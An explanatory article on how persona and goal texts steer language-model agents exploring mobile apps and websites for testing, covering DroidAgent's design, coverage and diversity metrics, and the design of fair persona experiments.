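# Personas and goals in language-model agents: how they shape autonomous exploration

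## What are a persona and a goal in a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model, which has learned to continue text by training on large amounts of it, receives a description of a situation and picks an action. The program carries out the action, describes the result to the model, and prompts it for the next one. Developers run such agents in apps, websites and games, often to look for faults before customers encounter them. An agent can follow a script or explore, meaning it acts without a fixed list of steps to find out what the software contains.

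Two short texts often steer that exploration. A persona, also called a virtual user profile, describes who the agent should act as, and a goal states at a high level what it should achieve. Both are ordinary prose in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and neither changes the model itself. *Autonomous Large Language Model Agents Enabling Intent-Driven Mobile GUI Testing* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) introduces DroidAgent, an Android testing agent. By default, DroidAgent starts from these two texts and one sentence stating that the persona has opened the app.

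### The agent loop

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the loop a compact mathematical form. At step t the environment is in some state Sₜ. The agent receives only a part of it, the observation Oₜ: the visible screen, say, and not the database behind it. The program then updates the agent's memory,

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁),

where Zₜ₋₁ is the reasoning that the model wrote at the previous step and Eₜ₋₁ is the feedback from the previous action. Next the model writes a new piece of reasoning or a plan, and after that an action:

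Zₜ ~ P(Z | Mₜ, Oₜ), Aₜ ~ π(A | Zₜ, Mₜ).

The sign ~ means that the model draws from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different actions on different runs. The action changes the environment, and the next observation starts the cycle again.

Persona and goal have no symbols of their own in these equations. Arunkumar and colleagues do list "profiling" as a component of an agent, next to perception, memory and tools, but in practice they equate it with the persona or the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. Persona and goal therefore work through the text on which the two distributions depend. An invented prompt for an agent exploring a flashcard app, the kind that people use to memorise vocabulary, shows where they sit:

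> Profile: Maya Lind is a 34-year-old nurse who is learning Portuguese. Her login is maya@example.com and her password is Teal-2291. She is curious and a little impatient. She likes to leave fields empty or paste very long text into them.
>
> Goal: Maya wants to find out everything the app can do.
>
> So far: Maya opened the app and created a deck called "Verbs".
>
> Screen: a list with one deck, "Verbs". Buttons: "Add card", "Study", "Menu".
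>
> Choose one action: touch, type text, scroll or go back.

After every action, the program rewrites the history and the screen description but leaves the profile and the goal unchanged, so the word "curious" is in the prompt every time the model picks a button. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes a scheme in which the profile also affects what the agent remembers and how it plans, and the profile, memory and plan together affect the action.

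### What a persona can contain

Some of Maya's profile is facts the agent can use. It can type her name, login and password into a form, and it can fill flashcards with Portuguese verbs. These facts can matter a great deal for reasons unrelated to character. Many apps show little more than a sign-in screen to a visitor without an account, and an agent whose persona includes a password gets past it.

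Dispositions such as "curious" and "a little impatient" don't specify which button to press. The model has to work out what a curious person would do on a particular screen, and it can only draw on what its training text associates with the word. Facts such as "nurse" and "34" also bring associations, so a profile can carry dispositions that nobody wrote down. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing agents, traces demographic role-play to statistical stereotypes already in the model.

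The sentence about empty fields and very long text is phrased as a character trait, but it is an instruction, because it describes a standard way of testing a form. A rough check is to delete the name and move the sentence into the goal. "Leave fields empty or paste very long text into them" keeps its full meaning there, while "Be a 34-year-old nurse" makes no sense as something to achieve. "Be curious" makes a little sense as a goal, so the boundary between dispositions and instructions is not sharp.

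People who write personas for testing apps have good reason to write them as instructions, because human testers differ in how they test. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026) sampled 1,500 records of crowd testers (people who test apps through an online platform) exploring apps. The testers differed in three ways: how methodically they worked through an app; whether they concentrated on clickable elements, input fields or the app's main functions; and what kind and length of text they typed. A persona built along these lines is close to a description of a test method. If it changes what an agent does, that mostly confirms that language models follow instructions. It doesn't show whether a biography would have had any effect. Experiments on "personas" are hard to compare because the word can mean a password, a temperament or a test plan.

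### Goal, task and step

A goal such as "find out everything the app can do" takes more than one action, so the agent first has to set itself a task, such as adding a card to the "Verbs" deck. It carries out the task in steps, each of which is one action on one screen: touch "Add card", type a question, type the answer, touch "Save". The goal lasts for the whole run, while a task lasts until the agent completes it or gives it up. The tester writes the goal, the agent works out the tasks, and the current screen limits which steps are possible.

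Not every agent keeps the levels separate. Arunkumar and colleagues describe hierarchical designs, in which one planner sets milestones and separate executors carry them out, and simpler designs that alternate between thoughts and actions. They call the simpler designs short-sighted because an early mistake can send the agent into an unproductive loop. A simpler agent still has a goal in its prompt, but its tasks may exist only implicitly, in the order of its steps.

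The more detailed the tester's instructions, the less the agent has left to explore. Maya's goal leaves the choice of tasks entirely to the agent. "Check whether a deck survives export and re-import" is still a goal, but it directs the agent to one part of the app. "Open the menu, touch Export, choose a file name" is a list of steps, and an agent that follows it does not explore.

A persona can also contain a goal. "Maya wants to pass a language exam in June" would fit in either the persona or the goal part of the prompt. This overlap is much older than language models, since the people who first worked with personas distinguished one from another largely by their goals.

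### Personas before language models

The idea of a persona comes from interface design. Don Norman (2004), in *Ad-Hoc Personas and Empathetic Focus*, defines a persona as an artificial person invented to help a designer understand the people who will use a product. In 1993, Norman found a group at Apple working with such figures under another name. The software designer Alan Cooper, who popularized the term, recalls in *The Origin of Personas* interviewing users of a product for analysts and finding three groups, "clearly differentiated by their goals, tasks, and skill levels". Cooper named them Chuck, Cynthia and Rob. Chuck used ready-made templates, Cynthia also wrote her own, and Rob was the IT manager who supported them. The engineers, who had resisted Cooper's designs, eventually began to talk about what Cynthia would do.

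*Personas* (Pruitt and Grudin, 2003) describes a more elaborate version of the method used at Microsoft. Teams created three to six characters per product and wrote a long reference document for each character, with footnotes to the supporting user research. The document covered the character's goals, fears, computer skills, attitudes to technology, leisure activities and demographics. Pruitt and Grudin mention in passing that some test teams had organised bug bashes (group sessions to find faults) around personas. In all of this work, a person read the description and imagined how the character would behave.

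Game researchers then built personas that could act. In *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018) had four personas play a small dungeon game in which a hero must reach an exit. Each persona was a utility function, a formula that scores the situations a move might lead to, and a search algorithm looked for moves that scored well. The Monster Killer's score was 0.7 times the share of monsters killed plus 0.3 times the closeness to the exit, minus 5 if the hero died. The Treasure Collector used the same formula with treasure in place of monsters. The Runner's score was closeness to the exit minus 0.01 for every step taken. Each persona consisted only of its goal, with no age or profession.

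Even so, the four personas did not always behave differently. Holmgård and colleagues ran each persona 50 times on each of 11 maps. On the map with the largest differences, the Monster Killer and the Treasure Collector wandered and then stalled until the time limit. The Runner and the Completionist, which was rewarded for interacting with as many objects as possible, took nearly the same short route to the exit. On the map with the smallest differences, all four reached the exit every time with similar scores, and the Monster Killer killed fewer monsters (11%) than the Treasure Collector (19%). An explicit numerical preference did not guarantee distinct behaviour, which also depended on what the map offered and how well the search turned the preference into moves.

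Other groups wrote rules for the agents' behaviour or derived it from recordings of people playing. Fernandes, Jørgensen and Poldervaart (2021), in *Adapting Procedural Content Generation to Player Personas Through Evolution*, hand-coded four players that tried to win a base-defence game in different ways. The Shooter, for example, always went after the enemy nearest the base. Barthet, Liapis and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans*, took 108 recorded human sessions of a racing game, grouped the players by similarity, and trained agents to imitate each group. A further approach gives an agent several numerical motives for exploring, and *Evaluating Environments Using Exploratory Agents* (2024) reports that different combinations of motives produced distinct patterns of exploration.

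Ariyurek, Surer and Betin-Can (2021), in *Playtesting*, point to a weakness in personas that learn by reinforcement, or trial and error guided by rewards. If a designer trains the same persona several times on the same level, the runs mostly look alike and differ only by chance. A human playtester, by contrast, remembers which routes she has tried and may take another. To address this, they propose a persona whose goal changes mid-game, for example from collecting treasure to killing monsters, and a method that searches for alternative paths.

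*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept of a persona in language models to research on dialogue and distinguishes two current uses. In role-playing, the persona describes who the model should act as, while in personalization it describes the user the model serves. An agent that explores a flashcard app as Maya is role-playing, even though Maya is a user of the app.

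Persona descriptions have since become far longer. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes large collections of synthetic personas, including one whose profiles have hundreds of attributes and approach a megabyte of text. The Runner's one-line formula assigns a definite value to every situation, but a megabyte of biography may contain nothing that helps an agent choose between touching "Study" and "Menu".

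### Two expectations

The hope that personas will help comes from how human testers behave. The crowd testers in *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* had no fixed tasks, only a document describing what the app was supposed to do, and they still worked in recognisably different ways. Barthet and colleagues expect players to develop entirely new styles of play that the designers didn't have in mind once a game is on sale. Several people with different habits will plausibly find more between them than one person who starts over several times.

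When one model is run repeatedly with one prompt, every run begins with the same text and the same screen, so the distribution over actions is also the same. If most of the probability is on "Add card", most runs start with "Add card", reach the same second screen, and choose from the same distribution again. Language models are prone to this concentration, which is known as mode collapse. A different persona changes the text that the distribution depends on, and it takes only a few lines to write.

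On the optimistic view, that change carries through to behaviour, and agents with different personas spread out over the app. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of agent designs, presents generated profiles as a way to simulate human-like variability. Some early evidence supports this view. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 personas to seven models and had them answer questions from five datasets, on subjects from mathematics to personal values. Because models often change their answers when someone merely rewords a prompt, the study included 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. For every model and every dataset, answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, so the personas had an effect beyond that of wording. But the study tested single answers, whereas an agent in an app makes a long series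 of choices, most of them among a handful of buttons.

Sceptics argue that personas add surface variety to the same default behaviour. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, reviewed simulations of societies of language-model agents. They accept that varied profiles diversify the agents' inputs, but deny that this alone keeps the agents' behaviour varied. Models may drift back to generic or socially approved responses whatever the profile, and pushing them harder to stay in role can produce caricatures.

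Arunkumar and colleagues write that profiles "narrow the search space", which they count as an advantage. It probably is one for an agent that has to write clean code. But an agent exploring an app may see less of it on any single run if its search is narrower, so the case for exploring with personas depends on different personas narrowing the search in different directions.

A tester might send three agents into the flashcard app, as Maya, as a cautious retired pilot and as a bored teenager. If the optimists are right, one might go through the backup settings, another might find the library of shared decks, and the third might break the card editor. If the sceptics are right, all three create a deck, add a card and start a study session, and only the topics differ: Portuguese verbs, cloud types and song lyrics. Each record would look in character when read alone. To tell the two outcomes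 apart, the tester has to list the screens and functions that the three runs reached and compare them with those from three runs of the same agent with no persona.

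## How are coverage and behavioural diversity measured?

A comparison of what several runs reached needs a list of what there was to reach. Coverage is the share of that list that a run gets to. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, give it a general form. For a list of M checkpoints c₁, …, c_M and a trajectory τ (the record of one run),

coverage(τ) = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the run reached checkpoint cᵢ and 0 if it did not. Their checkpoints were places, objects and states in text-based worlds such as a simulated household, and each agent had up to 100 steps to look around without a task. With screens, features, code branches or page types as the checkpoints, the same formula gives the measures that software testers use.

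### Screens, features, code and page types

Screens are easy to count on Android because every app has a manifest, a file that declares its activities, and an activity is roughly one screen. *Beyond Static GUI Agent* (2026) follows the common practice of treating the declared activities as the complete list. However, an agent may not be able to reach every activity on it. Yoon and colleagues found some that only another app can open, such as the settings for a home-screen widget.

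Coverage also depends on how results are averaged across apps. The agent DroidAgent's reported activity coverage of 61% is the mean of 15 percentages, one per app. Across all the apps combined, it reached 133 of 239 activities, or 56%. The two figures differ because the mean gives every app the same weight, so a small diary app where DroidAgent reached all 10 activities counts as much as an expense tracker where it reached only 15 of 40.

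Activity coverage measures which screens a tool reaches, but not how it uses them. In a flashcard app, both DroidAgent and Humanoid, an older tool trained on recordings of people using apps, opened the account screen, so it counts equally towards their coverage. Humanoid immediately went back, while DroidAgent signed in with the details in its persona and waited for the cards to synchronise.

Yoon and colleagues therefore also counted features, the distinct things an app lets its user do. DroidAgent covered an average of 13.9 features per app and Humanoid 7.3, and DroidAgent covered more features even on apps where Humanoid had opened more screens. Deciding what counts as a feature requires judgement, however, and Yoon and colleagues compiled their list from what the tools found, so it omitted any feature that every tool missed. In *Feature-Driven End-To-End Test Generation*, Alian, Nashid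 and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of web applications that scores feature coverage automatically. Researchers can use it without making that judgement in each new experiment, but only for the applications in the benchmark.

Code coverage is the share of a program's classes, methods, lines or branches that run during testing. A branch is one outcome of a decision in the code, such as what happens after a wrong password. An agent that only types the right password can visit every screen and still miss that branch. *CovAgent* (2026) reports class, method and line coverage alongside activity coverage, but only for a set of apps that other researchers had already modified to record which code ran. Code can run without anyone checking that the result is correct, and some of it runs for reasons unrelated to what the tester wanted to examine. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*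 leaves out code coverage for these reasons, since its agents had specific tasks and could score highly by wandering off them.

Websites have no manifest. Song, Wang and Martin (2026), in *PersonaFingerprint*, sort pages into types, such as homepage, search results and reviews, and calculate

coverage(p, s) = |page types that persona p visited on site s| / |page types that any persona visited on site s|.

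The denominator for coverage counts only the page types that at least one participating persona found. The group's combined coverage is therefore always 100%, and adding a persona that finds a new page type lowers every other persona's score.

### One run or the whole group

Let Vᵢ be the set of screens that run i visits and C the set of all screens. Union coverage is the share that at least one of k runs reaches:

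union coverage = |V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ V_k| / |C|.

The Jaccard overlap of two runs is the number of screens they share divided by the number that either of them visits:

J(Vᵢ, Vⱼ) = |Vᵢ ∩ Vⱼ| / |Vᵢ ∪ Vⱼ|.

It is 1 when two runs visit exactly the same screens and 0 when they have none in common.

Suppose an app has ten screens. Three runs without a persona visit {1,2,3,4,5,6}, {1,2,3,4,5,7} and {1,2,3,4,6,7}. Three runs with different personas visit {1,2,3,4}, {1,5,6,7} and {1,2,8,9}.

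| | No persona | Three personas |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage of a run | 60% | 40% |
| Union coverage | 70% | 90% |
| Mean Jaccard overlap | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Any two of the no-persona runs share five of the seven screens they visit between them, an overlap of 0.71. The overlaps for the three pairs of persona runs are 1/7, 1/3 and 1/7, which average 0.21. Each persona run visits fewer screens than a run without a persona, but the three persona runs together visit more than the three no-persona runs together. If this were a real app, a tester would cover more screens by leaving the persona out if there were time for only one run, and by using all three personas if there were time for three. The claim that personas make exploration "more diverse" therefore means little unless the writer specifies whether it refers to a single run, repeated runs of one persona, or a group of personas.

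The choice of list can hide the difference altogether. If each group's list contained only the screens that group had found, as in Song and colleagues' method, a no-persona run would score 6/7 (86%) and a persona run 4/9 (44%). Both groups would have a union coverage of 100%, so the comparison would not show the persona group's two extra screens.

Low overlap doesn't guarantee wide coverage either. If three runs each open only one of ten screens, and each opens a different one, their overlap is 0 but their union coverage is only 30%. *Ask on Demand* (2026) reports a case in which overlap and coverage both rose. Three agents worked on the same online shopping task and could ask one another for information. The sets of products they looked at overlapped slightly more than those of agents working alone, but together they looked at more distinct products.

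Union coverage also rewards luck, because one accidental visit counts as much as a visit on every run. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write tests for faulty code, guards against this by counting a fault as reliably found only if an agent finds it in at least two of three runs. All 16 combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5% of the faults, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single combination. That gap doesn't show that variety beats repetition, because it compares 48 runs with three. In the ten-screen app, screens 3 to 9 each appear in only one persona run, so repeat runs are needed to learn whether, for example, the persona that found screen 8 would find it again.

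### Variety of actions

Action entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the types of action available:

H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of steps on which the agent took action a. If half the steps are touches, a quarter typing and a quarter scrolling, H is 1.04 with natural logarithms. An agent that only touches scores 0, and one that uses four types equally scores log 4, or 1.39.

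The formula doesn't account for the order of actions or what they were applied to. Touching "Add card" twenty times scores 0, and so does touching twenty different buttons. To capture order, *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) separates entropy over the tools an agent uses from entropy over complete paths, such as search, then read, then answer. But path entropy can overstate the diversity of long runs. These almost never repeat exactly, so three runs that differ in a single step score the same as three runs with nothing in common.

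Entropy also depends on whether it is calculated for each run or over pooled runs. If one run of a persona only scrolls and another with the same number of actions only touches, each has an entropy of 0, but the two pooled have an entropy of 0.69. Song and colleagues pool all the runs of a persona, while *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates entropy for each run and then averages. Song and colleagues also combine entropy and page-type coverage into one score, α × H + (1 − α) × coverage. The weight α is hard to interpret because entropy can exceed 1 and coverage cannot. The score may also stay the same when a persona gains on one part and loses on the other.

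### Similarity of whole runs

Sets and counts discard the sequence of events. To keep it, researchers compare trajectories directly. With n runs of each persona and some measure of similarity, sim,

within-persona similarity of p = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ sim over all pairs of runs of p,

between-persona similarity of p and q = (1/n²) × Σ sim over all pairs with one run of p and one of q.

When personas are distinct and stable, the average similarity between runs is high within a persona and low between personas. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* uses both measures, under the names cohesion and separation, with five runs per persona and thus ten pairs within each. (Its printed formula for cohesion divides by five instead of ten, so ten similarities of 0.9 would average an impossible 1.8, but the accompanying text describes the correct average.) Confusingly, a low separation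 score means that the personas are far apart.

The similarities are computed from phrases that describe each action, such as "click save button". A language model converts the phrases into lists of numbers, and a second network condenses the sequence into a single list for the whole run. The similarity of two runs is the cosine of the angle between their lists. This method treats "save" and "confirm" as related, but a similarity of 0.6 doesn't correspond to a particular number of screens or functions. Because the phrases name only the action and the widget, the method can't distinguish typing "7:30" from typing "@@@" into the same alarm field.

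Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, Hamming distance, for agents that buy, hold or sell a share on each of 102 trading days. It is the proportion of days on which the agents' choices differ between two runs. It suits trading because day 40 is the same day in every run. In an app, one extra "wait" at the start shifts every later action by a step, so two nearly identical runs can appear to differ at almost every step.

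They then divide the mean distance between personas by the mean distance within them. A ratio above 1 means that runs of different personas lie further apart than repeats of the same one. The result depends heavily on what the distance compares. For GPT-5.4-mini trading Apple shares, the same runs gave a ratio of 1.21 for cumulative returns and 2.89 for actions. A ratio can also be high because an agent repeats the same action without responding to the market. Gemini-2.5-Flash, acting as an overconfident trader, bought Tesla shares every day in all five runs, so the distance within that persona was zero, which pushes the ratio up. Across 20 conditions, lower action entropy was associated with a higher ratio for returns (a correlation of −0.72).

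### The share of variation that a persona explains

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the total variation in some measurement that goes with a factor such as the persona:

η² = SS_factor / SS_total.

SS_total is the sum of squared differences between each run's value and the overall mean. SS_factor is the same sum with each run's value replaced by the mean of its group. Suppose typing makes up 10% and 20% of the steps in two runs as Maya, the nurse with the flashcards, and 40% and 50% in two runs as a retired pilot. The overall mean is 30% and the group means are 15% and 45%. SS_total is 1,000 and SS_factor is 900, so η² is 0.9.

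That 0.9 applies only to typing, and the same four runs could have visited exactly the same screens. It also depends on which personas are included, since one extreme persona can raise the figure for the whole set. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) use η² in *The Story Shapes the Agent* to compare the influence of ten personas with that of three stories wrapped around the same task. They point out that a factor with more levels would be expected to explain more variation, which favours the personas. They also average repeated trials before the calculation, which removes some of the random variation between runs and makes both η² values larger than they would be for single runs.

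### What a fair comparison needs

Union coverage can rise but never fall as runs are added, so the persona and no-persona groups need the same number of runs. Nine personas with five runs each should be compared with 45 runs without a persona. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* matched the groups this way for its combined results, running the no-persona agent nine times to match its nine personas.

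The runs also need equal time, and it helps to report their coverage at several points. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) compared six different learned policies with six runs of one policy. These were not language-model agents, but union coverage is calculated the same way. The six policies had covered 9.56 more units of orchard than the repeated policy after 40 actions per route, but only 3.42 more after 120. Part of the early lead came from covering the orchard faster, so measuring only at 40 actions would have overstated the benefit of variety.

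Each persona needs several runs so that its effect can be distinguished from chance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, raise the same problem with agent research in general, where the score from a single run can't show whether an agent is better or just lucky. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford repeated runs of DroidAgent.

The number of runs needed depends on how noisy the results are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from differences between set-ups rather than run-to-run noise. By the standard formula, the mean of n runs has a reliability of n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC). Reaching the usual threshold of 0.8 takes four runs per set-up if the ICC is 0.5, and 16 if it is 0.2.

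A small number of runs also limits what a significance test can show. In the trading study, Wang and colleagues used a permutation test to compare five persona runs with five no-persona runs. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten runs as persona runs, and the p-value is the share of these labellings that give a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the size of the difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. With three runs in each group, there are 20 labellings and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the ten-screen example could never pass the conventional threshold of 0.05 on this test, however different the two groups look.

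Finally, only the persona should change between conditions. The agent needs the same model, settings, goal and time limit, and the app must be reset before each run so that the agent doesn't find decks created in earlier ones. Maya's login details should stay in the prompt even when her persona is removed, or the experiment may mainly measure the effect of having her password. The trading study, though careful, changed more than the persona. Its no-persona prompt told the agent to use only the information provided, but its basic persona prompts did not include that instruction.

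Changing an agent's persona should also affect its behaviour more than paraphrasing the persona does. Luz de Araujo and Roth applied this control to single answers. Wang and colleagues paraphrased each trader's description twice, and in 15 of 16 comparisons the personas differed from one another more than the paraphrases did.

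## How do a profile and a goal steer an agent step by step?

DroidAgent is still a good agent to study closely, although it dates from 2023 and others have since outperformed it. Yoon and colleagues split its work among several prompts and described what goes into each, so a reader can follow the profile and the goal from when the tester supplies them to when the agent touches a button.

### Four modules and three memories

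DroidAgent has four modules, each a language model with its own prompt. The Planner sets a task, such as creating a flashcard. The Actor carries it out by choosing one action at a time. After each action, the Observer summarises what changed on the screen. When the task ends, the Reflector summarises how it went, and the Planner sets another. The Planner and the Reflector ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the Actor and the Observer on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

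The modules share three memories. Working memory holds the actions and observations of the current task, and the program clears it when a new task begins. Task memory keeps a summary of every finished task, and any lessons from it, for the rest of the run. Widget memory records what happened when the agent used each button or text field. When a widget appears again, the program condenses up to five relevant observations into a note on what it seems to do and adds the note to the description of the screen.

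Most of what the Planner needs comes from task memory, which supplies summaries of the 20 most recent tasks and five lessons from tasks that began on similar screens. Its prompt also lists the app's activities and how often the agent has visited each one. The prompt then gives what Yoon and colleagues call initial knowledge, which consists of the profile, the "ultimate goal" and the sentence about starting the app. In the experiments, the goal was for the persona to visit as many pages as possible and try their core functions. Under the standing instructions, a good task covers something new, is possible in the app, fits within the limit of 13 actions, and gives priority to core functions.

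The Actor receives the task, a condition for when it is complete, and a list of the widgets on the screen. It responds with an action and a target. It can touch, type, wait for a page to load, go back, or end the task early. After every three actions, GPT-4 reviews the task so far in a separate prompt and suggests a workaround if the Actor seems to be struggling. The Observer works from the differences between the old and new screens, because full descriptions of both would make a long prompt that might confuse the model.

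### A flashcard for Jade Green

Yoon and colleagues illustrate the cycle with AnkiDroid, a flashcard app. The persona, Jade Green, has a basic profile that includes a login for the app. When the example begins, the agent has already created a deck called "My Deck".

The Planner writes its reasons before the task. Here it writes that adding a flashcard is realistic, is a basic function of the app, adds variety, and is not too difficult because Jade Green already knows the page. The task is to give that deck a new card that asks for the capital of France, with Paris as the answer.

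The Actor types the question into the field labelled "Front" and the answer into the field labelled "Back". Its next prompt includes a full description of the screen. The agent is on its eleventh visit to this page and has used the "Save" button twice before. Widget memory contains a note that the button saves the user's input. The Actor responds with an instruction to touch "Save".

The critique then reports that the card seems to have gone into a deck called "Default" and suggests selecting "My Deck" before saving. At the end of the task, the Reflector records a success and three lessons, including that a dropdown list on the page selects the deck. The Planner's next task is to attach a photo to the card, which yields the lesson that cards also accept audio. A later task is to attach an audio clip.

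The same mechanism lets the agent reuse things it has made. In a diary app, over three consecutive tasks, the agent added an activity called "Gym Workout", opened its statistics and searched for it by name. Older tools have trouble with search functions like this one because searching for an arbitrary word usually finds nothing.

None of the published reasoning depends on who Jade Green is, and another name could replace hers without any other change to the text. The reasons for the flashcard task are the four criteria in the Planner's standing instructions, which would apply equally to Maya Lind or a retired pilot. Similarly, the reasons for adding an audio clip are that it is an important feature and that the task resembles the photo task. The profile could still have had some effect, because a model's written reasons may leave out things that influenced its choice.

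### Where the two texts enter

The profile and the goal go to different modules.

| Module | Other main inputs | Profile | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Past tasks, lessons, visited activities | Yes | Yes |
| Actor | Current task, recent actions, widgets on the screen | Yes | No |
| Observer | Differences between two screens | No | No |
| Reflector | Full history of the task, current screen | No | Yes |

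The same division can be written in the notation of the agent loop. Let p be the profile, g the goal, H the task memory, W the working memory and O the current screen. The agent draws a task T, and then draws actions A until the task ends:

T ~ P(T | p, g, H, O), A ~ π(A | p, T, W, O).

The goal affects which button the agent touches only indirectly, because it does not appear in the distribution for actions. It acts through the task that the Planner wrote and, more slowly, through H, because the Reflector is instructed to derive lessons that serve the goal. The profile appears in both distributions, so a word such as "impatient" could affect both which task is chosen and how the Actor carries it out.

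DroidAgent planned an average of 36 tasks per app and took about nine actions on each, or roughly 320 actions in two hours. The Actor therefore received the profile about nine times as often as the Planner did, but it usually has less to decide. In the flashcard example, the task already specified the deck, the question and the answer, so almost any user would have filled in the same two fields and touched "Save".

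The Planner has more freedom, so a persona can make more difference there. But the Planner's prompt also contains the four criteria and the list of unvisited activities, which are the same for every persona. When the goal is to visit as many pages as possible, most of that prompt favours breadth, so a cautious persona and a bored one may well get similar tasks.

### A password in the profile

A profile's effect is easiest to see when the profile supplies a fact. In AnkiDroid, for example, the login in the profile gave DroidAgent access to synchronisation, a feature Humanoid did not use.

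Two of the test apps, one for Wikimedia and one for social media, require a login at startup. Yoon and colleagues gave the older tools scripts to get past it. DroidAgent had no script, so it typed in the credentials from its profile, and it could touch the login button again if the server returned a temporary error. It reached only slightly more of the Wikimedia app than Humanoid did, 14 of the 17 activities compared with 12, and both reached three of the four in the social media app. The credentials were more useful in AnkiDroid, where the login appears during exploration and a startup script can't help. Some of DroidAgent's lead in features may therefore come from having an account to use rather than from better planning.

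An agent can also invent new facts from a profile. While pursuing a goal about interactions between several users in a simple chat app, DroidAgent registered one account with the persona's details and a second with a made-up variation of them. The email field cut off the second address, so the agent switched to a shorter one.

Some products reduce the persona to facts of this kind. Notte, which provides tools for browser automation, sells "personas" that consist of an email address, a phone number for verification codes and an optional store of passwords, with no age, job or temperament. By contrast, *Beyond Static GUI Agent* registers test accounts and scripts the logins for every tool, so no tool gains an advantage from having a password. In this setup, DroidAgent averaged 28% activity coverage over three one-hour runs on each of 30 recent apps, while four other language-model agents averaged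 between 29% and 41%. The apps and the time limit also differed from those in the original study, so DroidAgent's low figure does not show how much the password helped.

### Results on 15 apps

Yoon and colleagues tested DroidAgent on 15 apps, ten from the Themis benchmark and five from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Each tool had two hours per app. DroidAgent's mean activity coverage was 60.7%, against 51.4% for Humanoid, the best of the four comparison tools. It reached more activities than Humanoid on eight apps, the same number on three and fewer on four, but it covered more features on every app, nearly twice as many on average. DroidAgent also found five crashes, while Humanoid and Monkey, a tool that acts at random, each found four.

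DroidAgent reads the screen as text, and it had difficulty when the text left out something important. One note-taking app had icons without labels. A map editor had a single large element with several separate touch areas, and DroidAgent reached nine activities there, while Humanoid reached 12. On AnkiDroid, Humanoid's coverage also rose faster than DroidAgent's for the first half hour, but then it stopped rising.

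Over the 15 apps, DroidAgent set itself 374 distinct tasks. Yoon and colleagues checked them by hand and judged that 85% were viable, meaning the app supported them, and that the agent completed 59%. *Intent-Driven Mobile GUI Testing with Autonomous Large Language Model Agents* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), the conference version of the study, gives a total of 547 tasks. That implies that about 170, nearly a third, were repeats, even though the Planner's prompt included the 20 latest tasks and an instruction to cover something new.

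The Reflector's judgements were not very reliable either. Only 72% of the tasks it labelled as successes were complete, and it recognised 77% of all completed tasks. Since these labels go into task memory, a false success may lead the Planner to move on from a function the agent never managed to use.

A two-hour run cost between $13 and $22, with an average of about $18, at OpenAI's prices in 2023.

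### What the experiments left out

These results do not show how much the profile or the goal contributed. Yoon and colleagues ran ablations on five of the apps. One version had no access to the lessons and widget notes from memory, another also lacked the self-critique, and a third consisted of the Actor alone. Both memory and self-critique seemed to increase coverage. Later evidence also suggests that memory helps. DroidAgent's coverage rose from 28% to 55% when *Beyond Static GUI Agent* gave it access to experience from 60 other apps.

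No version of DroidAgent removed only the profile or only the goal. The Actor-only version lost the goal along with the Planner, but it also lost the tasks, the memory and the critique. The comparison with older tools doesn't isolate their effects either, because DroidAgent differs from Humanoid in almost every respect. GPTDroid, the other language-model tool in the study, is more similar to DroidAgent, but it ran entirely on GPT-3.5, and Yoon and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description.

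There was also only one run per app. The difference in activity coverage between DroidAgent and Humanoid was statistically significant (p < 0.045), but the test treats each app as one observation, so it doesn't measure how much the result for a single app varies between runs. Chance could explain a lead of one or two activities, as on AnkiDroid or the Wikimedia app.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to set up. In coinse's public *DroidAgent* repository, each persona is a text file that the tester selects with a command-line option when starting the agent. Changing the goal means editing a line in the script, where the goal about several users is an inactive alternative. The script stores the goal in the persona's data and uses the persona's name to write the initial knowledge. A no-persona baseline would therefore need a neutral substitute for the name, such as "the user", along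 with the login details.

### What later agents kept

*DynamicsLLM* (Cherief, Avellaneda and Moha, 2026), a later system, keeps DroidAgent's persona but replaces its goal. It uses DroidAgent to look for behavioural code smells, which are flaws that make an app waste memory or energy while it runs. The persona's ultimate goal is now to trigger as many events related to code smells as possible, and its initial knowledge includes a list of places in the code where the smells might occur. An ordinary user would never have this goal, so the persona adds little to the prompt except a subject for the sentence that states the goal.

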